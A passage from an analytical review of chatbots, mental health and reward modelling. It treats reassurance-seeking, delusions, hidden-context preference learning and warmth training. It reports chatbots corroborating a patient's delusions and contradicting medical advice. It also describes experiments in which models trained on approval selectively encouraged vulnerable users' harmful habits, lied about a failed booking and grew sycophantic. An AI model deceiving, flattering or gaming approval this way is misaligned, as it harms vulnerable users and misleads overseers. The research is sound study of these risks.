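The evidence that chatbots influence users is weaker than readers might infer from the tiny P value. Mehta and colleagues make clear that prediction over time doesn't prove causation. One difficulty is that the label "delusional" or "not delusional" is a crude measure of belief. The chatbot responds to the whole message, so its reply may reflect how convinced the user is in ways the label misses. The reply would then help predict the user's next message even if it had no effect on the user.

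The labeling could also create a link. The language model labeled each new message with the three previous messages as context, so it might have labeled a user's ambiguous answer as delusional because the chatbot's earlier reply was delusional. Comparing the results with labels made without that context would help settle this.

### Case reports and psychiatric records

A clinician can often reconstruct the order of events, which may not be clear from a chat log. *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, 2026) describes a 19-year-old man who believed that online media contained coded messages about a mission. He avoided drinking water in case it dissolved the messages. Doctors diagnosed a first episode of psychosis and prescribed an antipsychotic. Six weeks later he had improved only a little, and he was spending most evenings alone with an AI chatbot instead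 of playing games and using social media.

His delusions came before this heavy chatbot use, so the chatbot use is unlikely to have started them, but it could have prolonged them. It is also plausible that his psychosis led to the heavy use, because a young man who is still psychotic after six weeks may withdraw from other people and turn to a chatbot for company.

*Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) reports the case of a man in his 30s who came to an emergency department after a week of increasingly disturbed behavior. Drugs had triggered a manic episode with delusions. Excerpts from his conversations suggest that a chatbot corroborated the delusions and contradicted medical advice, which may have made him harder to treat.

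This case most closely matches the clinical worry about mania, since it involves a real patient and the chatbot's actual words. But nobody can say whether a more skeptical chatbot would have calmed him down, or whether he would have argued with it or closed the app. *The Parallel Consultation* (2026), a review of such reports, concludes that they can suggest how chatbots might reinforce delusions but can't establish that chatbots cause or worsen psychosis.

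Psychiatric records cover far more patients. Moore and colleagues cite a study by Olsen and colleagues, who searched a large collection of psychiatrists' notes and found 38 patients for whom a chatbot may have played a harmful role. This shows that the problem appears in ordinary clinics as well as in newspapers and support groups. The study doesn't measure how common the problem is, because psychiatrists don't ask every patient about chatbots, and *The Parallel Consultation* points out that patients who mention using one may not reveal what they told it.

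Notes are also likely to miss benefits. A psychiatrist has good reason to write down that a chatbot told a patient to distrust the doctors. If another patient felt less lonely one night after chatting for an hour, the patient may not think to mention it and the psychiatrist may not think to ask. A search of the notes could therefore find mostly harm even if benefits were more common.

### What users report

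People with OCD have described their chatbot use in online forums, including in the mostly negative Reddit posts that Barkhuff collected. These accounts show that some people recognize their own chatbot use as compulsive, which audits with simulated users can't show. But people who post about OCD and AI have probably already noticed a problem. Many have probably also learned from therapists or other posters that reassurance is bad for them, so their posts aren't independent evidence for the clinical theory.

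Aboujaoude's patient spent much longer planning business trips after he started using chatbots. This before-and-after comparison within one person is more informative than a complaint about AI in general. But his OCD or anxiety could have been getting worse for other reasons at the same time, and Aboujaoude would be less likely to hear from someone whose planning had become quicker.

Far more people report using chatbots for support in surveys than appear in studies of harm. Moore and colleagues cite surveys in which 24 percent of US adults had used chatbots for mental health and 16 percent had used AI for companionship. In the UK, an estimated 8 percent of adults use AI for emotional purposes every week. These figures don't show whether the use helped, and they depend on what respondents count as mental health or companionship.

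To learn why people keep using chatbots for emotional support, Vecchione, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Engagement-Optimized Care*, studied 18 people in the US over six months through interviews, diaries and group discussions. All 18 were already using chatbots this way at least once a week. They said the chatbots helped them put feelings into words, listened without judgment and were there when nobody else was. One participant felt "a lot less lonely." Another preferred not to burden friends, who get tired of hearing complaints.

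Participants also described becoming dependent on the chatbots and getting one-sided validation. Some had begun with practical tasks and drifted into confiding in the chatbot without noticing. One realized this only after wondering why a conversation was so upsetting. Many kept using the chatbots even though they knew about the risks.

The same feature could account for both kinds of report. A chatbot that never gets tired is valuable to someone who has worn out their friends' patience, but it also gives them one less reason to stop. A chatbot can help a person at one time and harm them at another, so dividing people into those helped and those harmed may be too simple.

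Several participants also had no realistic access to a good therapist. One had looked for therapy online and couldn't afford even the reduced price. A chatbot that validates too much might still be better than having no one to talk to, even if it would be a poor substitute for treatment.

The study can't show whether that improvement is real or how large it is. Everyone in it was already a regular user when it began, so it left out people who had tried a chatbot and given up. Only eight of the 18 took part in exit interviews.

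## Formal analysis: what a reward model can represent

If reassurance harms some users, a developer would want the reward model to score it lower for them than for other users. Whether the model can learn to do this depends partly on its mathematical form but mostly on the information it receives.

A reward model is a function *r*(*x*, *y*). It takes a conversation *x*, which may be one message or everything written so far, and a possible reply *y*, and returns a number. Developers usually fit it to human comparisons with the Bradley-Terry model, which gives the probability that a person picks reply *a* over reply *b*:

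P(*a* over *b*) = exp(*r*(*x*, *a*)) / [exp(*r*(*x*, *a*)) + exp(*r*(*x*, *b*))].

If two replies have equal scores, each has a 50 percent chance of being chosen. A difference of 1 gives the higher-scored reply a 73 percent chance, and a difference of 2.2 gives it 90 percent. Fitting means finding the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. Only differences between scores matter, because adding 5 to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged. With just two replies, the fitted difference is ln[P/(1 − P)], where P is the share of people who picked *a*.

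This formula allows the same reply to score differently for different users. The conversation is an input, so reassurance about the stove can score high after the first question and low after the tenth, provided all ten questions are in the conversation. Developers can also add information about the person. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) describes a method that learns a few basic reward functions and gives each annotator a set of weights for combining them. The method still uses the Bradley-Terry model, but the weights allow the same reply to score differently for different people. But they describe someone's usual preferences and would not show whether that person is currently manic.

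Real reward models are less flexible than the formula allows, because one set of parameters has to score every conversation. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) describes a proof that a simple linear reward model can rank two replies in the wrong order even if every annotator agrees on the right one. This can happen because getting that pair wrong improves the model's fit on other comparisons. The results below mostly assume unlimited flexibility and data, so more of either wouldn't solve the problems they describe.

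### When the state is hidden

If the person with OCD opens a new chat for each question, the reward model's input is the same as for someone with a passing worry. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) calls the missing information hidden context. The paper's example is a chatbot for college applicants. Most users come from well-off families and would rather not read about a grant for low-income students, so training makes the chatbot mention the grant less. This slightly improves the majority's experience and badly hurts the students who need the money.

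A similar example with the stove requires only two replies, reassurance and the gentler alternative that declines to settle the worry. Suppose reassurance leaves 90 percent of users better off by 1 unit and the other 10 percent, who are in a state of compulsive doubt, worse off by 20. Suppose also that users label their own conversations and always pick the reply that is better for them in the long run. Reassurance then wins 90 percent of the comparisons, so its fitted score is higher by

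ln(0.9/0.1) = ln 9 ≈ 2.2.

Its average value, compared with the alternative, is

0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 20 = −1.1.

The reward model predicts the choices perfectly but gives a higher score to the reply that does more harm than good. The fitted score would be the same if the harmed users had lost 0.5 or 2,000 instead of 20.

People who choose less consistently reveal slightly more about how much they lose. If users follow the Bradley-Terry model with these values, the 10 percent whom reassurance harms almost never pick it when their loss is 20, but pick it 27 percent of the time when their loss is 1. The overall share choosing reassurance is 65.8 percent with the loss of 20 and 68.5 percent with the loss of 1. The larger loss barely changes the data, and reassurance still gets the higher score.

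Siththaranjan and colleagues prove more generally that when context is hidden, standard fitting ranks replies by their Borda counts. A reply's Borda count, named after a voting rule, is the average probability that it beats another reply drawn at random. At the best fit, each reply's predicted average win rate matches its actual one (apart from a small adjustment if the developer penalizes extreme scores). A reply with a higher score always has a higher predicted win rate, so ranking by score gives the same order as ranking by Borda count.

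With two replies, the Borda count follows the majority. With three or more, the ranking also depends on which replies the developer compared. Suppose the stove example includes a blunt refusal as a third reply. Ordinary users rank reassurance first, the alternative second and the refusal last, while those in compulsive doubt rank the alternative first, the refusal second and reassurance last. Reassurance normally has the highest Borda count. But if more than 80 percent of the sampled replies are refusals, the alternative overtakes it even though users' preferences are unchanged, because everyone prefers the alternative to a refusal and only 90 percent prefer reassurance to one.

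*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) finds the same dependence in direct preference optimization, which trains the assistant on comparisons without a separate reward model. In one example, raising a third reply's share of the samples from 2 to 4 percent reverses the ranking of the other two.

Some developers take a majority vote among several raters before fitting, which further reduces the minority's influence. If three randomly chosen users label each comparison in the two-reply example, reassurance wins the vote 97.2 percent of the time, and its fitted advantage grows from 2.2 to about 3.5.

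Hidden context doesn't always distort the fitted ranking. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that this ranking matches the ranking by average value if the hidden differences between people affect every reply independently and in the same way. Ordinary differences in taste might come close to this. The stove example doesn't, because all the variation concerns reassurance. Harm that everyone shares is also easier to learn. *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (2026) proves that if people in every hidden context rank two options the same way, the fitted reward keeps that order. Comparisons can therefore teach a reward model to avoid a reply that is bad for all users, provided the raters recognize it as bad.

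### What better data could recover

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that when context is hidden, no method can always recover the ranking by average value from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data. *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training* (2025) gives an example in which the strategy with the highest total value loses because it is not the best choice for any single question.

Halpern and colleagues study the worst-case loss when every reply is worth between 0 and 1 to each person. The number η, which multiplies the score differences in the Bradley-Terry formula, measures how consistently people choose. In the worst case, the best reply is worth at least about η times as much on average as the one with the highest Borda count. Any method that gets only one comparison from each person can lose a factor of about η/2. The worst case gets worse as people choose more consistently,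 because someone who always picks their favorite doesn't reveal how strongly they prefer it.

Asking for numbers would help. If users rated each reply by its true value to them, on a common scale, ordinary least-squares regression would recover the average of −1.1. The developer might then replace reassurance with the alternative for everyone, which would be better on average but would take a small benefit away from 90 percent of users. Only knowing the state allows the best result:

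| What the assistant does | Ordinary users (90%) | Users in compulsive doubt (10%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reassures everyone | +1 | −20 | −1.1 |
| Gives everyone the alternative | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Chooses the reply by state | +1 | 0 | +0.9 |

Halpern and colleagues report that, under some assumptions, two comparisons from each person can be enough to work out what types of people are in the population. This could alert a developer that reassurance harms a minority of users, but it wouldn't identify those users.

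Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a remedy, distributional preference learning, which estimates a range of possible scores for each reply instead of one number. A wide range suggests that something hidden affects people's choices, and the developer can favor replies whose low-end scores are still acceptable. This makes disagreement visible, but it can't reveal the size of the loss in the two-reply example. With normally distributed scores, a 90 percent win rate fixes only the ratio of the average difference to the spread, at about 1.28. The win rate also doesn't show which of the two replies people disagree about.

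### When the label comes before the harm

The example so far has assumed that people in compulsive doubt pick the reply that is better for them in the long run. The clinical account suggests that they would often pick reassurance, because it relieves them. Suppose both groups now choose it 90 percent of the time, and the developer adds the user's state to the reward model's input. The fitted advantage of reassurance is ln 9 for ordinary users and also ln 9 for users in compulsive doubt:

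| What the label records | State hidden | State given: ordinary user | State given: compulsive doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-run benefit | Favors reassurance | Favors reassurance | Favors the alternative |
| Approval at the moment | Favors reassurance | Favors reassurance | Favors reassurance |

The reward model now has the information it needs to treat the groups differently, but the labels don't train it to do so, even though the true values are still +1 and −20.

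Waiting a little before asking for the label might not be enough. Suppose the net loss of 20 units combines 2 units of immediate relief with a later loss of 1 unit a day for 22 days. A user who answers after one day is still ahead by 1 unit, the same benefit an ordinary user gets. The total doesn't become negative until the third day.

*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) sets out three assumptions behind reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF): each person has a preference about a reply, the labeling task captures it, and combining the labels recovers the right answer when people disagree. A hidden state undermines the third assumption, and early labels undermine the first two. For example, someone with OCD may want both relief now and fewer compulsions next month, but a single label can't record both.

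In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) describe the problem of timing more formally. The foresight value is the benefit a person expects, given what they believe after the conversation. The hindsight value is the benefit expected under a separate model of the world that the assistant's reply can't influence. If a shopping assistant falsely claims that a television has 8K resolution, the claim raises the customer's foresight value but not their hindsight value. Training on immediate ratings therefore encourages replies that make people too optimistic. Liang and colleagues propose showing raters a simulated outcome before they choose.

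Reassurance that a stove is off differs from the false claim about the television because it is usually true. If the simulation ends with the user coming home and finding the stove off, the rater will probably approve of the reply even more. To capture the harm, the simulation would have to continue until the doubt returned and accurately represent how much the reply contributed to that.

### When someone else does the rating

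In practice, the labels often come from people who weren't in the conversation. AI companies and their suppliers hire annotators, partly because the companies can check that the work is careful, as *Users as Annotators* (2025) explains. A hired rater who reads the message about the stove isn't the person worried about it. Some raters may have OCD, but whether they do is unrelated to whether the user does. Even the 10 percent of votes against reassurance in the original example could therefore disappear.

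Showing raters the whole conversation helps only if they understand what they see. Suppose it contains all ten questions, and 30 percent of raters recognize compulsive reassurance seeking and pick the alternative. The other 70 percent pick reassurance, so it still scores higher by ln(0.7/0.3) ≈ 0.85. If each label is the majority vote of three raters, the gap grows to about 1.3. The alternative scores higher only if more than half the raters recognize the problem and pick it.

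Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026), in *What Users Cannot See*, tested whether ordinary raters notice a related behavior. They had GPT-5.6 reply to about 3,000 Reddit posts with no role, as a close friend, and as a therapist. As a friend, the model agreed more with users' interpretations of events and with their moral judgments of others. As a therapist, it offered other interpretations more often. It was more comforting in both roles than with no role. By majority vote, ordinary raters caught only 60 percent of the cases of agreement that both clinically trained raters identified.

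They also rated the friend and the therapist as similarly helpful. Training a reward model on those ratings would do little to make it score the therapist's replies higher. The researchers didn't follow any of the people who wrote the posts, so it's unknown whether the friend's agreement would have harmed them. Some of them were presumably right about what had happened.

Hiring experts may change individual labels without changing the model ranking that a developer checks. *Whose Gold?* (2026) compares ordinary crowdworkers with experts in the subject of each question. The two groups' labels ranked the tested models identically, but the groups often disagreed about individual replies, which are what reward models learn from. Three language models used as judges agreed more with the crowdworkers than with the experts, by 3.7 to 6.9 percentage points, so replacing people with an AI judge wouldn't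 necessarily bring the labels closer to expert opinion.

Letting users rate their own conversations would restore the connection between the label and the user's state, but Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, conjecture that it would also make reward models more sycophantic, because people who hold a mistaken belief tend to prefer replies that share it. A stranger rating the conversation is less likely to have the same misconception. Nobody has yet tested the conjecture, but if it is right, the effect would matter most for delusions, where the user knows their own situation best in some ways and is least able to judge the reply.

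### How optimization enlarges a tilt

A reward model affects users once a developer uses it to train or run an assistant. In the standard setup, training raises the expected score but penalizes the assistant for moving too far from its original behavior. The ideal result gives each reply a new probability proportional to

(original probability) × exp(β*r*),

where β measures how strongly training pursues the score. If the original model reassured half the time in the stove example, a score advantage of ln 9 raises this to 90 percent at β = 1 and to 98.8 percent at β = 2. Every user who sends the same message gets the same mix of replies, including those whom reassurance harms.

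A much smaller preference can have a large effect too. If raters choose reassurance 55 percent of the time, its score advantage is only 0.2. The assistant then reassures 55 percent of the time at β = 1, but 88 percent of the time at β = 10. The largest preference for agreeable replies that Bhattacharjee and colleagues measured was about this size.

Shapira and colleagues express the change as a covariance, a measure of how far two quantities vary together. Let *g* be 1 if a reply has the behavior of interest and 0 if it doesn't. Training then changes the share of such replies by

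Cov(*g*, exp(β*r*)) / *Z*,

where the covariance and *Z*, the average of exp(β*r*), are taken over the original model's replies. The behavior becomes more common if it tends to occur in replies with high values of exp(β*r*). For a behavior that is either present or absent, the change is also equal to

*p*(1 − *p*)(*m*₁ − *m*₀) / *Z*,

where *p* is the original share, and *m*₁ and *m*₀ are the averages of exp(β*r*) with and without the behavior. In the stove example at β = 1, this is 0.5 × 0.5 × (9 − 1)/5 = 0.4, which takes reassurance from 50 to 90 percent. The factor *p*(1 − *p*) is close to zero when the original model almost never shows the behavior, so training then has little to amplify.

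When optimization is weak, whether agreement increases or decreases depends on a simpler comparison, which Shapira and colleagues call the mean reward gap. Agreement increases if agreeing replies score higher on average than correcting ones. Stronger optimization can reverse this. Suppose every agreeing reply scores 1, a tenth of the corrections score 5, and the rest score 0. Corrections average only 0.5, so weak optimization makes the assistant agree more. At β = 1, the corrections that score 5 become so much more likely that the assistant agrees less.

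Developers can also use a reward model without further training, by generating several replies and keeping the one with the highest score. The size of the score difference may not matter in this case. If half the replies reassure and each of those scores slightly higher than any alternative, the selected reply reassures 94 percent of the time with four replies to choose from and 99.9 percent with ten.

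Shapira and colleagues also trace the gap back to the raters. They take pairs with one agreeing and one correcting reply and average the log-odds that raters prefer the agreeing one. If the Bradley-Terry model describes the raters correctly, this average equals the mean reward gap. Hidden states can break that condition because, as Shirali and colleagues prove, a mixture of groups that each follow the Bradley-Terry model doesn't generally follow it as a whole. In such cases, the gap is only guaranteed to favor agreement, and only if the raters' bias is large enough compared with the model's error.

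### Testing the prediction

To see how common such gaps are, Shapira and colleagues used factual questions in which a user suggests a wrong answer or challenges the assistant's reply. For each question, they generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that were factually correct, then scored them with publicly available reward models. Agreeing replies had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40 percent of questions. Correct replies scored higher on most questions, so these reward models don't simply favor agreement.

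A different language model then wrote several replies to each of the same questions, and the highest-scoring reply was kept. Choosing from more replies made the selected one more likely to agree with the user's mistake on questions where the gap favored agreement, and less likely on the others. The model was also more sycophantic after RLHF than before it.

The results support the predicted direction, but the size of the gap is less certain. The researchers used different instructions to produce the two kinds of reply and didn't control for length or tone, so the agreeing replies may also have sounded more encouraging. At least one question had no factual answer, since it asked for the assistant's favorite color and suggested blue. The experiments involved trivia more than distress and don't show who would be harmed.

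### Would penalizing agreement help everyone?

Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty λ from the score of any reply that agrees with a user's false belief. The smallest penalty that prevents training from increasing such agreement is

λ = (1/β) ln(*m*₁/*m*₀),

or zero if training wouldn't increase it anyway. If agreement with a delusion had the same score advantage as reassurance in the stove example, the penalty would be ln 9, which cancels the advantage exactly. Among all the ways to prevent an increase, this one changes the result of training the least. It doesn't correct what was there before, so a model that already endorsed the delusion half the time would go on doing so. The researchers prove these properties but don't test the penalty in training. It would also require a reliable way to detect both agreement and false beliefs.

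This penalty could help people with delusions, and probably ordinary users with mistaken beliefs. It would not reduce compulsive reassurance, because when someone fears that the stove is on and it is off, a reassuring reply corrects a false belief. The gentler alternative is to leave the question open, but a crude detector might count that as agreeing with the fear. The penalty could then push the assistant toward more reassurance.

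Applying the penalty to all agreement would also discourage the assistant from agreeing with a person with depression who has rightly stopped blaming themselves.

A developer could penalize reassurance directly instead. But if the users' messages are identical, one penalty has to apply to them all. Let *G* be the benefit of reassurance to ordinary users, *L* the loss to those it harms, and *s* the share of users harmed. Replacing reassurance with the alternative improves the average only if

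*s* > *G*/(*G* + *L*).

With a gain of 1 and a loss of 20, the threshold is about 4.8 percent, so the penalty helps on average when 10 percent of users are harmed. With the gain of 2 and loss of 3 in the earlier example, the threshold was 40 percent, so the same penalty would do more harm than good, and in both cases some users end up worse off.

The penalty can vary between conversations, and Shapira and colleagues derive a version with a separate value for each one. Their formula calculates that value from the reward model's own scores, so if raters like reassurance equally in every state, the penalty is the same for a first question about the stove as for a tenth. A developer who wanted a larger penalty for the tenth would need evidence of harm from a source other than the comparisons.

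## Experiments on reward models and on training

A reward model can score reassurance lower for someone in compulsive doubt only if it receives some sign of the doubt and has learned to use it. Some researchers have tested existing reward models by adding a description of the user to the prompt. Others have trained assistants on users' approval, or on warm replies, and then examined how the assistants responded to different people.

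### Adding a description of the user

In *Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas*, Harry, Ngong and colleagues (2026) tested three publicly available reward models on answers to 127 questions about social and political opinions and everyday dilemmas, such as whether to tell the truth even if it hurts. GPT-4o answered each question without seeing a user profile. Each reward model then scored that answer with no profile and with each of six psychological profiles of users, based on Reddit posts.

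The table gives the change in average score that each profile caused, in standard deviations:

| Profile of the user | Skywork | DeBERTa | ArmoRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distressed and vulnerable | −1.12 | −1.08 | +0.76 |
| Driven and assertive | −1.02 | −1.11 | +0.31 |
| Supportive and conventional | −1.02 | −0.90 | +0.58 |
| Risk-seeking and detached | −1.12 | −1.16 | +0.61 |
| Nonconformist and skeptical | −1.07 | −0.89 | +0.71 |
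| Self-actualized | −1.09 | −0.91 | +0.77 |

Harry and colleagues emphasize the first row. ArmoRM scored the answers higher when the user was distressed, while the other two reward models scored them much lower. They conclude that a developer could end up training an assistant to favor or neglect vulnerable users simply by choosing one reward model over another.

The other rows suggest a simpler explanation, which is that DeBERTa and Skywork reacted mainly to the presence of a profile, whoever it described. Both lowered their scores about as much for the confident, driven user as for the distressed one, and Skywork's six effects are all within 0.10 of each other. Only ArmoRM's effects differed much between users, and it raised its scores just as much for the self-actualized user as for the distressed one.

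The format of the profile may have caused much of the reaction. The profile was a card placed before the question, with personality scores and guidance on how to communicate with the user. GPT-4o wrote the answer without the card, so a reward model might lower the score because the answer doesn't follow the guidance. Testing a card of the same length about something irrelevant, such as the user's kitchen, would show how much the extra text alone affects the score.

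A lower score for a distressed user wouldn't necessarily change what an assistant learns, either. If a profile lowers the score of every possible reply by 1, it multiplies all the weights exp(β*r*) in the training formula by exp(−β). This common factor cancels, so the assistant would treat the distressed user as before. Training changes its behavior toward that user only if the profile changes the difference between the scores of two replies, such as reassurance and the gentler alternative. Harry and colleagues scored only one answer to each question, so they couldn't measure this.

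*Let Them Down Easy!* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared five kinds of reply to the same request, ranging from a flat refusal to full help. One of its 45 requests was for some classic jokes, which the user wanted either to collect in a light-hearted book or to rework to offend people. Five reward models, and GPT-4o acting as a judge, scored the replies. When the motive was malicious, most of them switched from preferring full or partial help to preferring a refusal.

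A reward model can therefore reverse its ranking because of a fact about the user. But malicious intent is probably an easy case, because developers have long trained models to refuse people who say they want to cause harm. The training data may contain few comparisons in which a kind, true answer is the worse one because the user has already asked the same question nine times. The reward models were inconsistent even for malicious intent, since two of them ranked full help first whatever the user's motive on a second set of requests that looked more harmful.

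Harry and colleagues also report that three chatbots responded in much the same way whichever profile they were given. However, each chatbot was instructed to answer *as* the person in the profile, so the test shows how well chatbots act out different personalities, not how they treat a distressed user.

### Should a score ignore who the user is?

Harry and colleagues propose that a reward model should give a reply the same score for every user:

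*r*(reply, question, user A) = *r*(reply, question, user B).

They compare this to evaluating teachers. A good teacher adapts to each student, but an evaluator shouldn't mark a teacher down for having students who struggle.

The rule conflicts with the idea of user-conditional harm. Even if reassurance about the stove helps the commuter and harms the person in compulsive doubt, the rule requires that it get the same score for both. The same applies to the alternative reply, so the two replies rank the same way for both users. Training on such scores doesn't reward an assistant for adapting to the user, although Harry and colleagues want assistants to adapt and designed their dilemmas so that anxious and confident users should get different guidance. Their later call for reward models that respond to psychological context in a consistent way is also hard to reconcile with the rule.

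A score that ignores the user has several advantages. A system that tries to identify vulnerable users will make mistakes, as Llama-3.1-8B did when it misclassified distress as delusion. Even a correct label can do harm, since chatbots in Yildirim's tests did somewhat worse at harmless tasks when the user mentioned a mental health condition. Someone with OCD who asks how to reset a router should get the same instructions as anyone else, and a reward model that scored cautious, simplified answers higher for this person would teach an assistant to be condescending. It is also easy to check that a score ignores the user, because an auditor can swap the profiles and see if it changes.

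The argument against the rule is that a reply's quality sometimes depends on its effects, which vary from person to person. A pharmacist reviewing a prescription for penicillin should judge it differently if the patient is allergic, and ignoring the allergy wouldn't be fairer to that patient. Likewise, a reward model that ignores a user's compulsive doubt favors the answer that suits most people, even though it may harm that user. The comparison with teachers also supports this argument, because an evaluator who knows nothing about the students can't tell whether the teacher adapted well to them.

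A narrower rule could satisfy most of both arguments by keeping the ranking of replies the same unless there is evidence that the difference between users changes how the replies affect them. This rule would forbid changing the instructions for the router because of a diagnosis, but it could allow a lower score for the tenth answer about the stove. Deciding how much evidence is enough is hard. For reassurance from chatbots, the evidence so far is mostly clinical theory and studies of reassurance between people.

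### Training on users' approval

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) showed that training can make a model behave differently with different users, and that rewarding user approval can make this behavior harmful. They repeatedly trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had already had safety training, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users.

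In one setting, users talked to the model as they might to a therapist, and some wanted support for a habit that was harming them. The researchers made a vulnerable minority of users approve when the model encouraged the habit, while the others approved of sound advice. Each conversation included background about the user. Even when the minority made up only 2 percent of users, the model learned to encourage the habit in them while giving the others appropriate advice.

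One would expect this result when a model has information about the user's state but learns from immediate approval. If the two groups had looked identical, the model would probably have given everyone the advice that 98 percent approved of. Because it could distinguish them, it could give the vulnerable users the replies that harmed them. Giving a reward model or an assistant more information about the user could therefore increase harm unless the ratings also improve.

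The model trained with 2 percent vulnerable users scored about the same as the original on benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity, so these common tests didn't detect the problem. Mixing ordinary safety examples into the training data improved the benchmark scores but did little to reduce the harmful behavior, even when they made up 75 percent of the data. Williams and colleagues also had another language model remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often helped, but in a setting where the model had learned to lie about a failed booking, it learned to steer users away from booking instead.

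The experiment shows that selective harm is possible, not that it is common. The researchers decided in advance which simulated users would reward bad advice, and they gave the two groups quite different backgrounds. The pattern persisted even when the vulnerable users' backgrounds didn't describe them as gullible. But a real user's state may be much harder to recognize, and real people don't approve of the same things every time.

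Later events support part of the concern. OpenAI thought that users' ratings had probably made ChatGPT more sycophantic in April 2025, and Sharma and colleagues found that Claude users rated potentially disempowering conversations above average. But neither case showed a model learning to single out a small group of users, and the evidence for that still comes from simulation.

### Training for warmth

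A developer who only wants an assistant to sound friendlier can also make it less reliable for some users. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) took 1,617 ChatGPT conversations that people had shared. They had GPT-4o make the replies warmer without changing their content, then trained five models on the rewritten versions. This study was separate from Ibrahim's three-week trial of sycophantic chatbots.

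The researchers tested the original and warm models on general knowledge, medicine, common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. The warm models' error rate was 7.4 percentage points higher on average. The researchers then repeated the questions with a sentence added about the user's feelings or attitude toward the chatbot:

| What the user expressed | Extra errors by warm models (percentage points) |
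|---|---|
| Nothing added | 7.4 |
| Sadness | 11.9 |
| Anger or happiness | No significant difference from 7.4 |
| Closeness to the chatbot | No significant difference from 7.4 |
| Admiration or deference toward the chatbot | 5.2 |

The drop in accuracy was thus about 60 percent larger for a user who expressed sadness. Warm models were also more likely than the originals to agree with a false belief. Their error rate was 11 points higher than the originals' when users stated such a belief, and 12.1 points higher when users also expressed an emotion.

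Warmth training increased errors in every row, so these differences are only in size. A single sad sentence also doesn't show that a user is clinically depressed. The study measured accuracy, not how users felt or what happened to them. If sad people benefit most from a warm reply, the overall effect on them could still be positive, at least when they aren't relying on the answer for a medical decision.

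Researchers disagree about whether warmth itself causes the errors. Ibrahim and colleagues trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, concise style. Those models did about as well as the originals or better. This suggests that neither the conversations nor the training process caused the errors, although cold replies differ from warm ones in more than warmth.

*Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* (Shi, Mehreen and colleagues, 2026) added a different control by training three models on 15,870 conversations from the same source, with either the original replies or warmer rewrites. Overall, training on the original replies reduced performance at least as much as training on the warm ones. On the three question sets that both studies used and that were scored only for correct answers, accuracy fell by an average of 6.3 percentage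 points with the original replies and 5.9 points with the warm ones. Shi and colleagues attribute the losses mainly to a mismatch between the long, casual training conversations and the short factual tests.

Both results could be right if rewriting also improves the replies. The original replies came from an earlier ChatGPT, and a newer model may have tidied them while changing their tone. That improvement could hide harm from warmth when warm rewrites are compared with unedited replies. A test that pressures models to contradict their own beliefs gives some support for this. In all three model families, training on the original replies gave the lowest honesty score, uniformly warm rewrites a higher one, and rewrites whose tone varied with the topic the highest. Uniform warmth seems to have reduced the gain from rewriting. The test has only 125 items, so some of these differences may be due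 to chance.

Varying the tone may avoid some of the loss of accuracy. When Shi and colleagues told GPT-4o-mini to be warm about everything, its score on a general-knowledge quiz fell from 73 to 62 percent. When they told it to be warm about emotional content and direct about facts, it got its best score on that quiz. In another experiment, they trained models on examples that were direct for math, firm when a user held a mistaken opinion, and warm for emotional support. This raised a Llama model's share of non-sycophantic answers, but only from 3.7 to 9.6 percent. The method also sets the tone by topic, so the two people asking about the stove would get the same tone.

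Kim, Jagdagdorj and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Warmth-Mediated Harm in Speech-Enabled LLMs for Mental-Health Conversations*, studied similar questions in a model that talks. They tested OpenAI's gpt-realtime as Microsoft offers it, without training it to be warmer. When medical questions came as speech instead of text, the model's accuracy fell by 3.4 percentage points for neutral questions and 5.1 points for questions that began with something like "I'm really scared about this." But the difference between these two drops could easily be due to chance, and expressing fear had no detectable effect on accuracy in either text or speech.

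This is consistent with the result for sadness, which concerned the extra errors caused by warmth training. An assistant without that training might handle an emotional question well. Fear and sadness may also have different effects.

Kim and colleagues also played the model 38 scripted conversations in which a user gradually confided a mental-health problem, then asked the model to check in every day or be their therapist. The model accepted in 58 percent of conversations when it replied in speech and 63 percent when it replied in text, a difference well within chance. In its spoken replies to this request, the model talked faster, more quietly and at a lower pitch than it had earlier, and its voice didn't become warmer. A warm transcript can therefore come with a less warm voice, which an audit of the text alone would miss. All the scripted users had a mental-health problem, so the experiment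 can't show whether the model treated vulnerable users differently.

### Giving the reward model better information

A reward model can miss harm that depends on the user because it lacks information about the user's state, because people rate a reply before the harm appears, or because raters don't recognize the harm. Most proposed remedies address one or two of these problems.

Adding information about the user addresses the problem of the user's hidden state. Zheng and colleagues measured how this changes a reward model's preferences, but not how an assistant trained on those preferences would behave. The information would also have to be current, but methods such as the one in *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* record only a user's usual preferences.

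Harry and colleagues suggest that states matter more than lasting traits. They scored three Reddit posts by each of 1,667 people and found that about 74 percent of the variation in psychological profiles was between posts by the same person. But this figure includes measurement error. When they scored the same post in two ways, the two scores for a given trait correlated at only 0.06 on average, so the share that reflects real changes in state could be much smaller. Still, the last few messages would probably be a better guide to whether someone is in compulsive doubt than a profile written months ago. Neither would fix ratings that record only immediate approval.

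### Scoring safety separately

OpenAI's "safe-completions" method reduces the dependence on a rater's overall impression by scoring safety against a written policy. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe how the company used it to train GPT-5. Earlier models mostly learned either to comply with a request or to refuse it. With the new method, a reply gets a helpfulness score *h* and a safety score *s*, each from 0 to 1, and its reward is

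*r* = *h* × *s*.

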